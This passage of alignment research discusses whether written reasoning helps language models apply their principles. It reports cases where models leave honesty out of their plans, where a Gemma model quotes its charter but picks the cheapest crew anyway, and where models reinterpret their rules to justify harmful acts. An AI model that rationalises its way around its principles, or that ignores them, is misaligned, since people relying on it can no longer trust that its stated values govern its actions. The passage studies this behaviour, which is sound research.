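Written reasoning helps models combine and recall facts, and it might help them apply values too. While reasoning in writing, a model might notice that an omission would be deceptive, recall its principles and decline. Guan and colleagues built on this idea in 2024 with deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about a written policy before they answer. Li and colleagues used a version of this method in their example conversations with written reasoning. When Qwen3-32B was trained on many more of these conversations, its misconduct came close to zero, as it did with the documents.

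This is probably the best reply for ordinary work, where a model has time to reason and many reminders of its principles. But reasoning can use only what the model retrieves. If nothing in a situation cues honesty, the model may write a long, competent plan that never mentions it. When a model searches its memory for a person's name, the missing name shows that the search is unfinished, but a plan can look complete even when it leaves out a moral consideration.

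A model can also recall principles without following them. Baines and colleagues trained a Gemma model on the charter documents and then used reinforcement learning on assignments that fitted both motives. In its written reasoning, the model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in midtraining, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or ignored them.

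When a model reasons about a principle, it may even reach a conclusion that defeats the principle's purpose. Li and colleagues found that models that had learned only a list of rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harmful acts. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules lowered the figure to 12%, and explaining the values behind the original rules lowered it to 2%.
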